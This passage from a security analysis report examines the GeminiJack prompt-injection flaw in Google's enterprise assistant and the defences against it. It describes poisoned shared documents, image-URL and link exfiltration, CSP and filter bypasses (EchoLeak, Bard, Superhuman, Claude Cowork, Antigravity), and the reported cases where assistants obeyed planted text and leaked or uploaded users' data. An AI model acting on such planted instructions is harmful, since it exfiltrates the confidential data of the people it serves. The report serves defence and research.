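This could mean either that the model ran new searches for those words, using the employee's access, or that it only picked out sensitive items from the results of the employee's own search. That search already covered mail, calendars and Drive, so its results could have come from all three.

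The difference corresponds to one that Google Research draws between two kinds of RAG. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) describes single-step RAG, in which the system searches once, using the user's question, and the model answers from the results. In its example, a user asks for the specifications of the server used in Project X, and the search finds project documents that mention only the server's ID. A single-step system cannot look up that ID in another database, so the user gets a partial answer or none.

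Agentic RAG can search repeatedly. One component plans which sources to consult, another rewrites the question as several queries, and in Google's version a further component checks whether the results are sufficient. In Google's example, a doctor asks about a patient's medication, diet and allergies. The first search finds nothing on allergies, so the system searches again for "rashes" and finds the missing information.

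In a multi-step system, the text that one search returns can determine what the next search looks for. If a server ID in a document can prompt a new query, an instruction in a poisoned document may be able to do the same. This can't happen in a single-step system, which finishes searching before its model reads the planted text.

Google published this account in June 2026, about a year after Noma found the flaw, to announce a new feature for developers. It explains the two possibilities but does not establish how the assistant worked in 2025. Google Cloud's reference architecture shows a single search followed by an answer, which weakly suggests that the model only sifted existing results, but that document does not describe the assistant Noma tested either.

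Descriptions of the attack suggest that Gemini ran new searches. In the passage that Paganini reproduces, Noma writes that the AI "interprets the instructions as legitimate queries" and executes them across all the Workspace sources it can access. In SC Media's version, the attacker tells Gemini to run a search, such as one for emails from the sales department, and to put the results in the image address. Levi told TechNadu that the address contained internal data "discovered during searches". New searches would also better explain Noma's example. A single search for "Q4 Budget plans" would return budget files anyway, but it would return material on an acquisition only by luck.

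On the public evidence, the model probably did issue new searches. However, the statements above all come from Noma or rest on its report, and people use "search" loosely for looking through a text as well as for querying an index. Google confirmed that the description was accurate, which adds some weight, but its confirmation covered the findings as a whole and did not mention this step. A log of the queries would settle the question, as would a demonstration in which the stolen item was unrelated to the employee's question, but the press descriptions of Noma's video do not say what the employee asked or what the attacker received.

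If Gemini ran new searches based on the planted instructions, the attacker could steal material unrelated to the bait document's subject. The attacker could use a Doc about budgets to fetch salary letters or legal advice, as long as the employee could open them. Each search would still return a limited number of passages, so taking years of email would have required a great many searches or unusually long results.

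If the model used only the material retrieved for the employee's question, the attacker could steal only information related to that question. The theft could still have been serious. In the hardest level of Abdelnabi and colleagues' competition, the profit forecast was in the ten emails retrieved for the user's own question, and the winning attacks extracted it without a second search.

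## How the image request carried data out

The model gathered the sensitive material by searching on Google's servers under the employee's account, and only the employee received the answer. To get the data, the attacker needed something on the employee's side to contact an outside server, which a browser does whenever a page includes an image hosted on one.

### Why displaying an image contacts a server

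A web page reaches the browser as text in a format called HTML. For each picture, the text includes an image tag, which gives the picture's web address. When the browser reads the tag, it requests the picture from the server named in that address. It does this without asking the user, since a page may contain dozens of pictures and approving each one would be tedious.

A company's web page can include an image from anyone's server, unless the page's content security policy forbids it.

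The first part of the address, the domain name, identifies the server to contact. The rest specifies what the browser is requesting, and it can hold almost any text. A map site, for example, may put coordinates in the address of each piece of map. Companies that send newsletters often include an invisible image whose address contains a different code for each recipient, so that the request for the image shows who opened the message.

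The browser has to send this text before the server can reply, because the text identifies the picture being requested. The attacker therefore receives the text whether the server returns a picture, an error or nothing.

### From the model's answer to the attacker's log

In GeminiJack, the model wrote an image tag into its answer and put the stolen text at the end of the image's address. The data left the company only when the Gemini Enterprise page rendered the tag as an image, which made the employee's browser request that address from the attacker's server. If the page had displayed the tag as plain text, the employee would have seen the company data in it, but the browser would have sent nothing to the attacker.

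Levi blames this step, telling TechNadu that "Google didn't filter HTML output," so the tag sent a request to the attacker's server when the image loaded. TechFinitive quotes the same words, so the two articles count as one piece of evidence. The statement is still believable because Noma's video showed data leaving the product, which could not have happened by this route if Google had removed the tag.

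Levi's statement doesn't make clear whether Google had no filter or had one that missed this tag. Google knew about the risk, at least in a related product. Tenable's *The Trifecta*, a study of other Gemini flaws, found that Gemini no longer rendered external images "the way it once did".

The attacker needed only an ordinary web server to collect the data, because such servers usually log the requests they receive. Red Hat's *About output size of field in httpd access log* quotes a customer's log settings, which record the time, the line containing the requested address, the type of browser, the page that led to the request and the network address of the computer that made it. An attacker with a similar log could read the stolen text in it and might also be able to tell which company the text came from.

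Firewalls were also less likely to block the request because it was outgoing. They mainly stop outsiders from connecting to a company's computers, and they usually let employees' browsers connect to outside websites. EchoLeak also sent data out through an image request.

### How much one request can hold

Noma took "lengthy emails" this way without measuring the maximum, but a rough calculation gives an idea of what one request could carry.

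English words average about five letters, so a 1,000-word email has about 5,000 letters and 1,000 spaces, or 6,000 characters. An address can't contain spaces, so each one has to become a three-character code. Without punctuation, the email takes up

5,000 + (3 × 1,000) = 8,000 bytes

Web servers limit the length of a request's first line, which contains the type of request, the address (usually without the domain name) and the version of HTTP, the protocol that browsers and web servers use. Apache, a widely used web server, has a default limit of 8,190 bytes, according to its manual. The type and version take up about 13 bytes. If the address carried a 1,000-word email, the words would leave roughly 180 bytes for punctuation, line breaks and the rest of the address. These would probably use all of that space or slightly exceed it.

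Nginx, another common server, has a similar default limit of 8 kilobytes and returns an error if the request line is longer, according to O'Reilly's *Nginx HTTP Server*. The HTTP standard sets no maximum but recommends that all software support at least 8,000 bytes, as quoted in *long url*, a page about testing servers with overlong addresses.

The table applies the same arithmetic to other material. The sizes are illustrative, and the last column assumes Apache's default limit.

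| Material | Bytes in the address | Requests needed |
|---|---|---|
| An API key of 40 characters | 40 | 1 |
| A 200-word email | 1,600 | 1 |
| A 1,000-word email | 8,000 | 1, if punctuation fits |
| A 1,000-word email in Russian | 33,000 | 5 |
| A mailbox of 20,000 emails, 200 words each | 32 million | about 4,000 |

The Russian email is much larger because each Cyrillic letter takes six characters in a web address. The row is based on the assumption that Russian words are as long as English ones.

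An attacker who runs the server can raise the 8,190-byte limit, so it is a guide to how much they could receive without changing the server's settings. Apache's *Fix documentation on LimitRequestLine* records a user's finding that newer versions no longer had a fixed ceiling, and Apache corrected its manual. Willy Tarreau, who develops server software, told a web standards mailing list that many developers had added settings to extend such limits in rare cases.

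Even with the server's limit raised, the browser or a company's web gateway might have rejected a very long address. The model may have been a tighter limit, because it had to write the whole address token by token and AI products limit the length of an answer. A model copying a long text may also make mistakes or stop early. Google has not published the length of the longest address the assistant could produce in 2025.

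Levi's report fits these figures well, since one request to a server with default settings could carry an email that most people would call lengthy. Noma's result gives little support to Paganini's claim about years of emails. The mailbox in the table contains four million words, about as many as forty long novels, and no assistant would write that much in one answer. An attacker might collect a mailbox gradually if the same poisoned document worked in thousands of searches, but this would be slow and much easier to notice.

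How much data one request can carry matters less for small secrets. An API key, a password or the price in a planned acquisition takes up well under 100 bytes, and any of them could be worth more to an attacker than a year of someone's email.

### What the employee would have seen

The employee got the information they had asked for, according to SecurityWeek, and "no warning signs appeared", according to Noma's report, which Paganini quotes. None of the coverage describes exactly what the answer looked like on screen, which would have depended partly on what the attacker's server returned. The employee would have seen nothing unusual if it returned a tiny transparent picture, but an error might have made the browser show its small missing-image icon, which most people would take for a glitch.

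The answer may also have taken longer than usual, because an address containing a 1,000-word email would be longer than most answers and the model might have needed several seconds or more to write it. An employee who noticed the delay would have had little reason to connect it with a theft.

### What the company's security tools would have seen

Data loss prevention (DLP) tools look for sensitive information leaving a company, for instance in emails or file uploads. Expert Insights writes that these tools "saw only a routine AI query, followed by a normal image load". Ticong gives much the same account and adds that email scanners found the content clean and that security software on employees' computers found no malware or stolen credentials.

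Neither article mentions a test with a DLP product. Noma, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, said only that such tools "weren't designed to detect when your AI assistant becomes an exfiltration engine", not that none of them could detect it.

The claims about email scanners and malware are easy to believe, because an email containing the planted commands is just text. James Maude, a technology executive at the security firm BeyondTrust, pointed out to TechFinitive that traditional controls scan for executable code or scripts, and the commands were neither.

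A DLP tool had a chance of catching the theft only if it inspected web requests, either in the browser or at a gateway that all of the company's web traffic passed through. A tool on the company's network could not have detected the documents being gathered, because the assistant searched the mail and files on Google's servers. A tool that checked only outgoing emails and uploaded files would also have missed the theft, since the attack involved neither.

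Such a tool would also have needed to read the address itself. Noma calls the request "ordinary HTTP", but it was probably encrypted, because current browsers generally try to load images over an encrypted connection when the page uses one. Some companies have gateways that decrypt employees' web traffic for inspection, and a DLP rule there could have found a credit card number or the word "confidential" in the address. A rule looking for a phrase of several words might have failed unless the tool first turned the codes for spaces back into spaces.

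### How normal the traffic looked

Browsers load images from outside servers all day, so Ticong's description of the image request as "indistinguishable from normal browser traffic" is roughly true of the kind of request, but not of every detail. A request carrying a long email had a very long address, and it probably went to a domain that few or none of the company's employees had visited before.

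Addresses of this length are rare. Apache's manual advises administrators to keep the 8,190-byte default under normal conditions, which makes sense only if nearly all legitimate requests fit within it. Apigee is a Google product that manages traffic between programs, and its support page *414 Request-URI Too Long* describes a limit of 7 kilobytes. The page's example of a rejected request is 7,244 bytes long, shorter than the address for a 1,000-word email would be. The example comes from a log that records request length, so an administrator with such a log could search for unusually long requests.

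Whether a company could have noticed the request therefore depends on what it logged. A log of domain lookups would show only that a computer had looked up an unfamiliar name. A network log without decryption would normally add the time and the amount of data sent, but eight kilobytes would be hard to notice in a day's browsing. A gateway that decrypted traffic and logged full addresses would have recorded the stolen text itself. If the employee was at home and the laptop connected directly to the internet, the company's network might have recorded nothing. Gemini Enterprise's own audit logs are a separate record.

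Even with full logs, someone would have had to search them for the image request. Employees of a large company may load millions of images a day, and advertising networks also use long addresses and unfamiliar domains, so an alert for either feature alone would produce many false alarms. An alert for very long image addresses at domains new to the company would produce far fewer, and it would have had a good chance of catching the theft of a long email. It would probably have missed a stolen API key, because 40 random-looking characters are common in image addresses.

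Noma's claim that the traffic looked normal is therefore fair for small thefts and for companies that keep only basic logs, but too strong for a large theft from a company that logs full addresses. An alert would usually have come too late to stop the first theft, since the text reaches the attacker as soon as the browser sends the request. But a company that still has full logs from 2025 could search them for such requests and see exactly what an attacker took.

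## What Google changed in retrieval

Public accounts of Google's changes are short. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Google altered the way both affected products, Gemini Enterprise and Vertex AI Search, interact with the systems that index and retrieve documents for them. It also reports that Google fully separated the two products, so Vertex AI Search no longer uses the same model-powered workflows or RAG capabilities as Gemini Enterprise.

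Expert Insights writes that the new interactions are meant "to prevent instruction/content confusion", and Ticong writes that Google tightened the pipeline "to block hidden instructions", but neither explains how. Noma wrote in its own post, as quoted by SC Media, that the fix "addresses the core issue of instruction/content confusion in the RAG processing pipeline".

Levi told SC Media that Google had not disclosed the technical details and that Noma did not know which architectural changes Google had made. Levi said they might include cleaning the retrieved content, changing the rules for parsing it, or restructuring the RAG pipeline.

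Noma probably couldn't know that the fix addresses the core issue without knowing what the fix is. It could have rerun its attack and seen it fail, but that wouldn't show which step failed. The search might no longer return the poisoned document, the model might ignore the instructions in it, or the page might no longer load the image. Noma's claim about the core issue is probably based on a general description from Google.

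### What separating the products would achieve

Separation makes most sense as a way to contain flaws. If two products share a model workflow for retrieved text, a weakness in that workflow affects both, and changing it for one may break the other. With separate workflows, Google could restrict how Gemini Enterprise treats a company's documents without affecting a retailer that uses Vertex AI Search for its product pages. The retailer's search would also no longer depend on a workflow built for an assistant that can read mail and calendars.

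The separation does much less to protect the employee in Noma's example. Gemini Enterprise's purpose is still to retrieve documents and give them to a model. A poisoned Doc can still reach the model if the search returns it, whether or not other products share the same systems. Any protection for Gemini Enterprise's users must therefore come mainly from the other reported change, to retrieval and indexing, about which even less is public.

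Vertex AI Search still uses RAG after the separation, although a quick reading of the press reports might suggest otherwise. The service is now called Agent Search, and Google Cloud's *Agent Search release notes* show that Gemini 2.5 Flash became its default model for writing answers in August 2025. In May 2026 Google gave selected customers a version that plans and runs several searches in sequence. A developer who uses the service to search documents that outsiders can edit still faces the risk of planted instructions.

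It is also unclear how complete the separation is. According to a November 2026 copy of Google Cloud's *security overview* for Gemini Enterprise, customers must enable the Discovery Engine API, the programming interface that Vertex AI Search also uses. Employees' browsers still connect to an address that begins with "vertexaisearch". This is consistent with the press reports, since two products can share an interface and a web address but run different model workflows. "Fully separated" probably refers only to those workflows.

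The release notes offer a little more evidence that the two products were diverging. In the first half of 2025, Google often announced the same search features for both within days, including document relevance scores, charts in answers and a way to skip parts of web pages. After 9 July 2025, only one new search feature appears in both sets of notes, support for more Office file types on 5 November. However, the drop in shared announcements began before August, when Google confirmed that it had Noma's report, and Google may just have stopped listing the same feature twice.

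### The advisory

Expert Insights wrote on 9 December 2025 that Google had documented the fix in an advisory "published today", but did not give its title or number. Google Cloud announces security flaws in numbered bulletins, so a formal advisory should be easy to find.

Google Cloud's central list, *Security bulletins*, has no entry on GeminiJack between 14 October 2025 and 11 August 2026. The last bulletin of 2025, dated 8 December, concerns Cloud Data Fusion, and the next is from 7 January 2026. The bulletins are numbered without a gap in each year, so Google does not seem to have removed one. Two narrower lists, the *Security bulletins* for Agent Platform and for Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, have no entry on the flaw either. The only item dated 9 December in the release notes for either product is about pricing for Vertex AI Search.

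On the available evidence, Google Cloud did not issue a public bulletin about GeminiJack. Google may have written privately to customers or published a notice somewhere else, but a simpler explanation is that Expert Insights mistakenly attributed Noma's report, which had come out the day before, to Google.

Google could have issued a bulletin for GeminiJack even though customers had nothing to install. Many of its bulletins tell customers that no action is required, including one for a much like flaw that Google disclosed in December 2024. An attacker inside a company's protected network could get data out through Gemini's programming interface by encoding it in the web address of a media file. That flaw received a medium severity rating and an entry in the public CVE catalogue of vulnerabilities. Google also explained the fix in one sentence, saying that under that network protection the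 interface now returns an error if a request gives a web address for a media file.

Customers would have known which step Google had blocked if it had published a similar sentence about GeminiJack. Google has not explained why it published nothing. It may put planted instructions in a different category from ordinary software flaws, or it may have worried that details would help attackers look for a way around the fix.

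### What the release notes record

Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise release notes* from January 2025 to 22 October 2026 do not mention GeminiJack, Noma or the separation of Vertex AI Search. Neither do the entries for 5 to 20 November 2026 copied in Releasebot's *Gemini Enterprise Updates & Release Notes*.

Google does report security issues in these notes. On 6 February 2026 it reported fixing a flaw that could have let an attacker intercept data by registering a storage name before Gemini Enterprise used it. On 7 May it reported that it had accidentally exposed several programming interfaces and had since restricted access to them. Customers did not need to act in either case.

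Several other entries have some bearing on the attack:

| Date | Change | Reason Google gives | Possible connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 June 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Flash writes the assistant's answers in the US and global regions | Better chat experience | Models differ in how often they obey planted text |
| 14 July 2025 | The product decides which data to ingest | Less data to ingest in each sync | Alters indexing |
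| 15 July 2025 | Customers can no longer configure the assistant's system instructions | To keep the instructions from being overridden | Protects Google's own instructions to the model |
| 23 September 2025 | Tighter permissions for ServiceNow incidents | Fewer data leaks | Reduces what a search can return |
| 31 October 2025 | The product always hides the details of the model's thinking | To protect sensitive information | Removes a possible warning sign for the employee |
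| 17 November 2025 | Users must authorise a source's actions before the assistant can take them | None | Limits actions such as sending email |
| 30 March 2026 | Administrators can include Drive documents from outside the organisation | None | Affects whether an outsider's Doc can appear |
| 27 July 2026 | The assistant shows its reasoning and its use of tools | Transparency and a faster first response | An unrequested search may become visible |

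Google does not link any of these changes to Noma's report. The first six came between the report and its publication, but Google updated the product many times in those months, and some of those updates would look relevant to almost any flaw.

The entry of 15 July 2025 records that Google removed a setting for system instructions, the standing directions a model receives before the user's question. Customers' administrators controlled that setting, but a poisoned document reaches the model through the search results. Removing the setting could therefore have helped only if Google's standard instructions warned the model about retrieved text and some customers had replaced them. The entry looks more like a fix than the others do because prompt injection is an attempt to override system instructions. It predates Google's confirmation in August that it had received Noma's report, though engineers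 could have started work before anyone replied to Noma.

Google switched the product to Gemini 2.5 Flash in June. The AI Agent Index contains only a guess about which model the product used, but Google had named one in these notes. If Noma found the flaw on 6 May or 5 June, it did so before the switch. The new model may have been less vulnerable to the attack, but Google worked with Noma on a fix from August, so it evidently did not think the new model had solved the problem.

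The entry of 30 March 2026 describes a setting called "Include cross-domain documents", still in preview, that lets the product search and index Drive documents from outside the organisation. Google would hardly need to add it if such documents already appeared by default. This suggests that an outsider's Doc would not have appeared in the search by default, and that Google's instruction a month earlier, that a company should own the files it wants to search, described a real restriction.

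Noma's steps suggest that this restriction did not apply when it ran its tests. Google may have added it afterwards, perhaps as part of the fix. If so, four or five months later it gave customers a setting that turns off that part of the fix. The evidence is circumstantial, and Google may always have had the restriction for some kinds of Drive connection. Either way, a company that switches the setting on makes it easier for a stranger's Doc to reach the model.

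Google hid the details of the model's thinking in October 2025, then began showing reasoning and tool activity in July 2026. If the assistant ran new searches for salary letters after a question about budgets, a visible record of its steps might have shown them. This is better than nothing, but it is a weak safeguard because an employee would have to open the tool activity section and find the searches odd.

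The remaining entries from 2026 mostly describe new controls for administrators. In July, Google let them restrict which sources employees can connect and which outside addresses the connectors can contact. It added policies for sensitive content in August and finer permissions for individual apps and data stores in September. The limit on outside addresses would not have stopped GeminiJack, because it applies to connections from Google's servers, and the stolen data left through the employee's browser.

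### Marking and screening retrieved text

Researchers have tested several kinds of fix that Google could have used, and the results suggest roughly how much protection each could offer.

The simplest defense is to mark retrieved text so that the model can distinguish it from the user's request. For example, a developer can put a special character between the words of a document and tell the model never to follow instructions in text marked this way. Hines and colleagues at Microsoft tested this in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024). Marking cut the success rate of their attacks from over 50% to below 2%, with little effect on the model's performance on ordinary tasks.

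However, those attacks were fixed in advance, and a real attacker can keep changing an attack until it works. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences, including Microsoft's marking method, against attacks adapted to each one. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

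An outsider attacking Gemini Enterprise would have had a harder time than these researchers, who could try repeatedly and see each result. The attacker in Noma's example plants a Doc and may wait weeks for someone to retrieve it. But an attacker could buy the same product and practise on it, so a company should not rely on this difficulty for long.

Screening means checking retrieved text and withholding anything suspicious before the model reads it. Levi recommended it to SC Media, saying that effective detection requires inspecting every source that feeds an agent's context, including documents retrieved through RAG. Google's screening tool, Model Armor, became available for the product in September 2025. The filter Zhou and colleagues tested let through roughly one in six of the planted pages that had reached the top ten results without it.

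The earlier example of a company with 1,000 employees, with five retrievals a week and a model that obeys 2% of the time, shows what a filter like that might be worth. Without one, the attacker could expect a success every ten weeks. If the filter let through one planted document in six, the expected number of successes per week would be

5 × 1/6 × 0.02 ≈ 0.017

That is about one success every 60 weeks. An attacker who planted ten such documents on different subjects could restore the rate to one every six weeks. This assumes that documents that pass the filter are no more persuasive than the rest, and that nobody rewrites documents to get past it. So a filter can make theft much rarer and give the company more time to notice an attempt, but a patient attacker would probably still succeed.

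### Training the model to ignore instructions

Google can also train the model to resist these attacks, as Shi, Lin and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025). In their tests, Gemini handled a user's email, including an attacker's message designed to make it send out private details. Automated attackers repeatedly rewrote the message, using Gemini's responses to improve it. The researchers then trained Gemini on examples of such attacks, so that it learned to carry on with the user's request.

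The training helped. One automated attack that had succeeded in nearly every scenario with Gemini 2.0 succeeded in only a little over half with Gemini 2.5. That is a big improvement, but the attack still succeeds too often for anyone to rely on the model alone to protect a mailbox. The researchers also found that more capable models are not automatically safer, partly because they are better at following instructions of every kind. They recommend combining training with other defences.

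The assistant began using Gemini 2.5 Flash in June 2025, so it may have benefited from this training before Google made any specific fix. Newer models resist such attacks even better, as Abdelnabi and colleagues found with GPT-5.2, though they did not refine their attacks against that model over many attempts.

Marking and training both leave the decision to the model, so they work only if it judges correctly each time.

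### Separating planning from reading

Another approach is to assume that the model will sometimes obey planted text and limit what can happen when it does. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich built such a system, CaMeL, and described it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025).

CaMeL uses two models. The first receives the user's request but none of the retrieved content, and it writes a short program that sets out the steps to take. The second reads the content and extracts the data the program needs, but it has no tools and can't add steps. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks the data against a set of rules before any action. A rule might forbid sending text from a confidential file to anyone who couldn't already open the file.

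With this design, an employee's request for budgets would produce a plan such as "search for budgets, summarise the results, display the summary". The poisoned Doc would reach only the second model. Even if that model followed every instruction in the Doc, the attacker could no longer choose what to steal, because the model could not add a step to the plan, such as a search for salary letters.

The attacker might still get some data, because the second model reads the poisoned Doc together with the real budget files and could copy figures from them into an image address in its summary. To stop this part of GeminiJack, the system would have to protect more than the search. It would also have to treat displaying an image as a way of sending data out, and apply its rules there.

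On AgentDojo, a standard set of office-style tasks for testing agents, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84% for a system without the defence. The guarantees cover only actions that break the rules, so a planted document can still make a summary wrong. Somebody also has to write the rules, and CaMeL uses nearly three times as many tokens, which makes each answer slower and more expensive.

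Google has not said that Gemini Enterprise uses this design, though its own researchers helped develop it. "RAG pipeline restructuring", one of Levi's three guesses, could describe a change like this, but it could equally describe a much smaller one.

### Whether the confusion can ever be removed

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body that advises on computer security, thinks prompt injection may never be completely fixed. It explained why in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published on 8 December 2025, the same day as Noma's report.

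Developers fixed SQL injection, a database weakness, by sending commands and data separately. The NCSC argues that it is a mistake to expect a similar fix for prompt injection, because a language model has no built-in distinction between commands and data. It calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into misusing its authority. Programmers can usually fix such a program, but with a language model they can only make the confusion rarer and limit the damage.

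The NCSC therefore advises developers to rely on safeguards in ordinary software and to keep powerful tools away from a model while it reads text from outsiders. A system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

Researchers who design around the model accept most of this, but they argue that a system can be secure even if its model can confuse instructions with data, because the surrounding software can keep the two apart, as CaMeL tries to do. For the actions that the software's rules cover, protection then doesn't depend on whether the model was fooled.

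The two sides disagree mainly about how much useful work an assistant can do within such limits. Company search is a fairly easy case when the employee only wants an answer, because the system can plan the search from the question alone. It gets much harder when an employee asks the assistant to do whatever the finance team requested in its latest email. The right steps then depend on the text of the email, which the planner is not supposed to read because an attacker could have written it.

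Google has been moving its product towards that harder case. In July 2025, while the flaw was still open, Google let the assistant create and send emails. On 19 November 2026, according to the copies on Releasebot, it released a single connection to Microsoft 365 that lets the assistant send mail and share files. A day later it made about 80 other outside data sources generally available. They include Intercom and Zoho Desk, which companies use to answer customers' questions, so much of the text in them comes from people outside the company.

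## What Google changed in rendering and how such fixes have held

GeminiJack worked only if the employee's browser loaded an image, so Google could have stopped the theft at that last step even if the model still followed the planted instructions. Levi traced the leak to HTML output that Google did not filter. The obvious fix was to start filtering it, but Google has not said whether it did.

The published accounts of the fix cover only what goes into the model. Google Cloud's release notes for 9 September to 22 October 2026 list no change to how the app displays images or HTML, and nobody seems to have published a retest. Google probably did change how the page handles images, because Noma had given it a demonstration that ended in an image request, and blocking such requests is fairly simple.

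A thread on Google's developer forum, *Gemini Enterprise Image/media preview*, is weak evidence that Gemini Enterprise filters outside images. A user's custom agent could display images elsewhere, but Gemini Enterprise showed a broken robot icon in their place. The user calls the product by its new name, so the thread probably dates from October 2025 or later. A permissions problem would also explain the icon, and the thread is about custom agents rather than the built-in search.

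Customers could learn more about rendering than about retrieval, because rendering happens in their own browsers. A web server sends its content security policy (CSP) with the page, so anyone with an account can read it.

### Google's layered defences and the products they covered

Google already had a filter for this kind of leak in other products. Chat assistants usually write their answers in Markdown, a notation for headings, links and images that software converts into HTML. Google's post *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (13 June 2025) describes a sanitiser that finds the addresses of external images in Gemini's Markdown and does not render them. Google wrote that this made EchoLeak, a Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw published two days earlier, "not applicable to Gemini".

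By then Noma had reported an image leak in Agentspace, either eight days or more than five weeks earlier, depending on how the date is read.

Google's statement and Noma's finding can both be true, because the post uses "Gemini" to mean Gemini in Google Workspace and the Gemini app, and does not mention Agentspace or Vertex AI Search. A customer could easily have missed that limit. The security firm Checkmarx later cited the post for the general claim that Google Gemini prevents zero-click data theft.

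Besides the sanitiser and the defences inside the model, the post lists classifiers that Google was still rolling out to screen emails and files for malicious instructions. Gemini also removes suspicious links from answers, asks the user to confirm risky actions such as deleting calendar events, and shows a notice when it has blocked an attack.

Google left Agentspace out of a post advertising its sanitiser, so the product more likely had no sanitiser than one that missed Noma's image tag.

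Google had closed the same leak in other products before. Embrace The Red's *Google Cloud Vertex AI*, a security researcher's blog post, describes it in Generative AI Studio, a developer tool within Vertex AI. Google confirmed the report as a security issue in 22 minutes and then fixed the leak. In 2024 the researcher found a similar leak in Google AI Studio, another developer tool, which had no CSP to restrict images. In that demonstration, an employee uploads performance reviews, one of which contains planted instructions, and the tool sends everyone else's reviews to the attacker one at a time. Embrace The Red reports that Google fixed this leak too.

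So Google knew how to fix the problem well before Noma's report. But a filter in one product doesn't protect another that builds its page separately, and nobody seems to have made sure that each new product had a filter.

### Removing images from the answer

The simplest control is to delete every external image from the answer before the page displays it. If the filter catches them all, the browser requests no external images, which stops the zero-click leak whichever server the attacker uses. However, the assistant can no longer show a chart or product photo stored elsewhere. Microsoft leaves this choice to customers for some of its agents. Its *Control image rendering and embedded URLs* describes a setting that blocks all images and links in an agent's answers and shows a short notice in their place.

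Finding every image is hard because an image can be written as an HTML tag, in Markdown or in one of several less common notations, and a filter written for one may miss another. 0DIN's *Faking the pipeline data exfiltration in Google Antigravity* describes an attack on Google's AI coding tool that exploited this. The planted instructions had the agent write the image in five formats, because only one had to load for the attacker to receive a secret key.

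Gemini's sanitiser has failed at least once. Adversa AI's *Google Workspace Gemini Agent Security Risks*, a security vendor's rating of the product, reports that a researcher bypassed it and sent Workspace data out through automatic image loads. The method relied on quirks in how software turns text into links, and on trusted addresses that forward a browser to another site. Google paid the researcher a reward. Adversa AI's account is second-hand and undated, so the bypass may have come before or after Google declared EchoLeak "not applicable".

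A filter works better on the finished HTML than on the model's text because it can delete everything except a short list of permitted elements, whatever notation the model used. The filter has to run last, since any later step that turns text into links or images could add elements it would have removed.

### Allowing only approved addresses

A provider that wants to keep some images can allow them only from approved addresses, usually with a Content Security Policy (CSP). Just before loading an image, the browser checks its address against the list and sends no request if the domain is not on it. A CSP therefore blocks unapproved images that slipped through a filter, whatever notation the model used. According to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, Microsoft used a CSP in 2023 to fix a data leak through images in Bing Chat.

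The list of approved domains is the weak point, because an approved domain may host a service that outsiders can use. This happened in 2023 to Bard, Gemini's predecessor, soon after Google gave it access to users' personal documents. Willison's *Hacking Google Bard* describes an attack that, like GeminiJack, began with a shared Google Doc. The planted instructions made Bard put earlier data from the conversation into an image address. Bard's CSP allowed images only from Google's own domains, but anyone can run small programs on one of those domains through Google's Apps Script service. The attackers wrote an Apps Script program to receive the data. Google said it fixed the problem.

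Reddy and Gujral explain that EchoLeak got past three defences in turn. The attacker's email was worded as an ordinary request to its human recipient, so Microsoft's classifier for planted instructions let it through. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the email and wrote a link containing sensitive data. Copilot's output filter removed links written in the usual notation but missed this one, which used a rarer notation. At this point the attacker could already steal the data if the employee clicked the link.

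The researchers replaced the link with an image so that the user would not have to click, but the CSP blocked the image because the attacker's domain was not approved. However, Microsoft had approved a Teams service that fetches any web address it receives. The researchers put the attacker's address, with the stolen data in it, inside a request to that service. The browser allowed the request because it went to Microsoft, and the service then contacted the attacker's server.

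Microsoft had received the report in January 2025 and deployed a fix on its own servers in May. In June it published an advisory for CVE-2025-32711, although customers had nothing to install.

The same weakness reappeared in January 2026 in Superhuman, an email application with an AI assistant. A planted email made the assistant submit material from dozens of other messages, some of them financial, legal or medical, to the attacker's Google Form. Willison (2026) explains that Superhuman's CSP allowed the Google domain that hosts such forms. He also describes an attack on Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, which could contact only approved domains. Anthropic's own domain was among them, so the planted instructions included the attacker's Anthropic key and told the agent to upload the user's files to the attacker's account, which it did.

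A safe list of approved domains would therefore leave out any domain where an outsider can run a program, collect submissions or have requests forwarded. This is awkward for Google because it offers many public services under its own name. It could approve only the exact server that holds the product's icons instead of everything under google.com. Neither Google nor Noma has published the list Gemini Enterprise uses, if there is one.

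### Fetching images through the provider's server

The provider can also use an image proxy, which fetches images and passes them to the browser. In *Data exfiltration via Markdown image tags*, Archestra, which sells AI security software, recommends a strict proxy that fetches images only from approved domains and first removes the query string, the part of an address after a question mark. Archestra writes that with these rules "the exfiltration channel just closes".

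That depends mostly on the approved list. An attacker can put stolen text in an earlier part of the address, where it would remain after the query string is removed. Without a list, the proxy would deliver the data, much as the Teams service did in EchoLeak.

An unrestricted proxy could even make a theft harder to spot. Google's server would contact the attacker, so the employer's network would record only a connection to Google. An employer searching its logs for very long requests to unfamiliar domains would find none.

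### Links, and leaks of a few letters at a time

If the page blocks images, the attacker can still have the model write a link with the stolen data in its address. The attack is then no longer zero-click, because the employee has to click the link. But many people would click it, since it appears in a tool they trust and might be labelled as the source of the budget figures.

Google's June 2025 post describes one defence in which Gemini checks links with Safe Browsing, Google's service for identifying dangerous websites, and replaces suspicious links with a notice. This helps against sites already known for phishing or malware, but a new domain that an attacker registers for a single theft may have no record of abuse.

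Another defence is a warning page. In Colab, Google's online programming notebook, clicking a link opens a Google page that asks users to confirm before they leave. Embrace The Red found that links to Google's own domains skipped the warning. As in the Bard case, that exception is risky because outsiders can put content on some of those domains.

A more promising method is link grounding, which removes any address the model wrote that does not appear in its source material. *Securing Workspace GenAI at Google* (2026), notes on a March talk by Google's Nicolas Lidzborski, lists it among the output controls he recommended for Workspace. Link grounding should work well against GeminiJack if it also covers images. The full address in that attack contained data the model had just collected, so no document could have included it beforehand.

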